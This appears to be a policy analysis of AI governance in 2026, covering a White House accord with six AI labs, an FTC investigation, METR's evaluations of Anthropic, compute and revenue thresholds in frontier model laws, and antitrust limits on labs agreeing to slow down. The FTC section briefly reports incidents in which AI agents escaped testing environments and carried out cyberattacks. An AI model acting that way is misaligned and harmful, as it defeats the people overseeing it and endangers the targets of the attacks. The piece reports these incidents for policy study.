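Later on September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is one page long and sets no penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

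The original text had no dates either, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump had set up to oversee the accord. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), by December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a first meeting of its board committee.

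The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also write its own standards, so the auditors may confirm only that a lab does what it has chosen to do. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with rules the company did not write.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord and circulated it before the signing, with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials. A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rejecting one set of commitments and then writing a lighter one is good evidence that a company influences the rules. It is weaker evidence that large companies agree on what they want, since Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the same lunch but their companies did not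 sign.

A dominant firm with influence over its regulator might want costly rules, to keep newcomers out, or weak rules, to be left alone. The accord fits the second aim better, because it puts no burden on anyone who has not signed. That could change if its terms became law, and the text suggests that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A law that required every developer to hire an outside auditor and form an independent board committee would be trivial for Google but a serious burden for a startup whose board is its two founders.

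The task force might also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers have had such an organization for decades, but a federal agency approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it could not supervise the companies in a comparable way unless Congress acted.

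A separate arrangement that predates the accord gives newcomers more reason to worry. In June, Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

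Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. A founder who does not know the threshold cannot tell whether her next model will face a month's wait. The large labs helped to review the document, so they can plan around it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates in September, asked the president to publish the framework. Expecting a few labs to dominate may itself do some damage, because officials who expect this have little reason to consult the other labs, which then compete under rules they have not seen.

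The accord supports the claim that it is easy to get a few labs to agree, since six companies signed on one day and accepted deadlines about two months later. Whether they are easy to bind is less clear, because they have so far bound themselves to very little that they did not propose.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, does not need a lab's consent to investigate it. On September 30, the day after the signing, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), so the accord did not prompt it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped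 testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. By October 15 the agency had subpoenaed both labs, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

The investigation is based on the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The law works well against a lab that tells customers its product is safer than it is, but poorly against a lab that uses a dangerous model only for its own research, since no consumer has bought anything. It can also reward labs for keeping their safety policies vague, because breaking a detailed published policy may count as deceiving customers.

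News reports differ on METR's role in the FTC investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as one of the organizations under investigation. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026) summarizes the CBS report, which mentions METR only among those from whom the agency plans to request information. The difference matters because METR holds material that labs gave it in confidence. If the FTC obtains that material, officials will learn things no lab would have volunteered, and the labs may then tell the next evaluator less.

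Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Holding both jobs could strengthen oversight, because companies may take the accord more seriously when one of the officials behind it can subpoena them. It could also weaken oversight, because an official who wants the accord to succeed has some reason not to embarrass its signatories. The subpoenas came to light eleven days after Trump named him to the task force, which is mild evidence against that worry, though the outcome of the investigation will be much better evidence.

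### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR depends on permission, but it saw far more of Anthropic than any published document shows. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and in return METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on what was missing. The redactions covered most of the key evidence, and Anthropic said they were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR freely published its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

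An episode from August shows why such access matters. Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

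A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below a threshold, when the company itself was unsure. METR corrected that impression because it could compare the two versions. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in the same way because most of the best evidence is missing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, who runs policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

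An evaluator with only a few labs to study might hesitate to criticize them, because losing access to one would take away a large part of its work. METR nonetheless published its view in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized, among other things, the size and framing of an internal staff survey. Anthropic then widened METR's access, and in October gave six METR employees equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and sets the condition that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses.

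This is one lab, and it chose to be examined. After METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR's staff acknowledged that their methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A lab with something to hide could also choose not to invite reviewers.

Anthropic gave competition as the reason for the redactions, which is a point in favor of concentration, since a lab with no rivals would have no one to keep such evidence from. But METR would then have no other lab to compare it with. A public authority could solve the problem without reducing the number of labs, because it can read secret evidence without publishing it. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, while requiring it to protect trade secrets.

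### Which developers the laws cover

Legislators have mostly decided who must comply with frontier model laws by the amount of computing power used to train a model, sometimes together with the developer's revenue. They measure computing power in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or whose model the Commission designates | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
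| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, due to take effect in January 2027 | Same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European duties for such models include testing for serious risks, reducing them and reporting incidents. They have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start imposing fines a year later. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report when they release a model.

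The 10²⁶ threshold reaches developers that spend roughly $140 million or more on chip time to train a model, and the European threshold of 10²⁵ reaches those that spend about $14 million or more. These estimates assume that one of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, manages 40 percent of that during training and costs $2 an hour. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million hours of chip time.

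Almost no application-layer startup trains a model on that scale. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The heaviest duties therefore do not explain why founders build wrappers instead of models.

Compliance costs a small developer proportionally more. If it takes $10 million a year, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue spends 2 percent of it, while Anthropic, at its May 2026 annualized rate of $47 billion, spends 0.02 percent. But a company that has spent $140 million on a single training run will not quit because of a $10 million expense. The need for chips and engineers keeps out far more entrants than paperwork does, and at their current levels these thresholds probably protect the incumbents very little.

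Revenue thresholds may be too generous to newcomers. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Later amendments replaced this test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which has $5 billion in new funding and no product to sell, could easily meet the old threshold but would stay below the new one for years. California's lighter duties would hardly affect it either, since they apply mostly when a developer releases a model. If a newcomer makes the breakthrough that some of its investors hope for, a revenue test will cover it late.

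Computing thresholds can also miss capable models. By the calculation above, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending would have bought about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold. And as computing gets cheaper, fixed thresholds will cover smaller companies. If the price of computing fell 30 percent a year, a run that costs $140 million today would cost $48 million in three years. However, the Commission can revise the European threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

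At $47 billion a year, Anthropic earns $1 million every 11 minutes, so California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would have little effect on it. The European maximum is 3% of revenue, or $1.4 billion for Anthropic. A fixed fine deters less as an industry concentrates, unlike one set as a percentage of revenue.

### When rivals agree to slow down

The race models suggest that labs would be safer if they all slowed together. Having only a few labs should make such an agreement easier to reach, but also more legally suspect. The American Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty is similar. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, which is the kind of harm these laws exist to prevent. An agreement between firms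 with nine-tenths of the market could hurt buyers far more than one between firms with a tenth, but only the larger agreement would slow the frontier.

Carmakers have tried something similar. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued them for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The carmakers agreed to delay technology that would have helped the public, whereas labs would be delaying technology that might harm it. But competition authorities have learned to distrust rivals who jointly decide how fast to innovate.

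Safety is a poor defense in American antitrust cases. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors may not defend an agreement to limit competition by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable. An AI lab's lawyers could argue that its case is different, since an AI disaster could kill people who never bought its products. Relying on that argument would be risky, because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

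Approval from officials would not remove the risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had broken the law by propping up prices, and that tacit approval from government employees who knew of the scheme would not have made it legal. No statute backs the Super Intelligence Force, so it could not give labs immunity. Ferguson's FTC might decline to bring a case, but states, customers and a later administration could still sue.

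Labs nevertheless have several legal options. Each can slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November. They can jointly ask Congress to slow everybody, because the courts protect petitions to the government even when competitors make them together. They can also share research on safety tests. If they notify the authorities first, a 1984 law limits antitrust damages to actual losses, and that law was later extended to organizations that set standards. None of these options allows labs to agree privately on release dates.

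Governments have granted wider exemptions when they supervised the result. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defense when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement, and federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix brokers' commissions because Congress had put a federal agency in charge of them. A self-regulatory organization for AI could have the same protection if Congress created a supervisor for it. In Europe, the Commission once allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models because the benefits to buyers and the environment outweighed the loss of choice.

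Anthropic asked American regulators as early as 2023 for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would permit. Guidance would help with the easy cases, such as sharing test results. For a pause, a law that set the same limits for every developer would be more reliable, because labs would not have to reach an agreement and those that refused to cooperate would still have to comply. However, the law would apply only within the country that passed it.

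### Developers outside the arrangements

The six signatories include the leading American labs but not every developer that can build a strong model. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it still faces some outside oversight. In May it agreed, along with Google and xAI, to let the Commerce Department's AI center test new models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Safe Superintelligence and Mistral did not sign either, nor did any of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models now handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter.

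Open-weight models are harder to oversee even when the developer cooperates. A lab that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw the model or add filters. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, and users can train the safeguards away. Tests before release therefore matter more for these models, yet the American arrangements give the government no power over a developer in Beijing. The European rules formally cover more developers, since they apply to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

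The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump played down further cooperation the following week, saying he did not want to do anything because the United States was leading. Daws reported that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants the task force to prioritize open-weight security and talks with China.

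How much the developers outside the six leading American companies matter depends on the danger. If it comes from the most capable systems, including those that labs keep for their own research, then a handful of companies account for most of it, and watching them closely is very useful. If it comes from criminals who need only a fairly good model, inspecting the six misses many of the models they would use. Strict rules for the six could also push some customers to models that nobody inspects, although those who pay most for the hardest work would be the slowest to leave.
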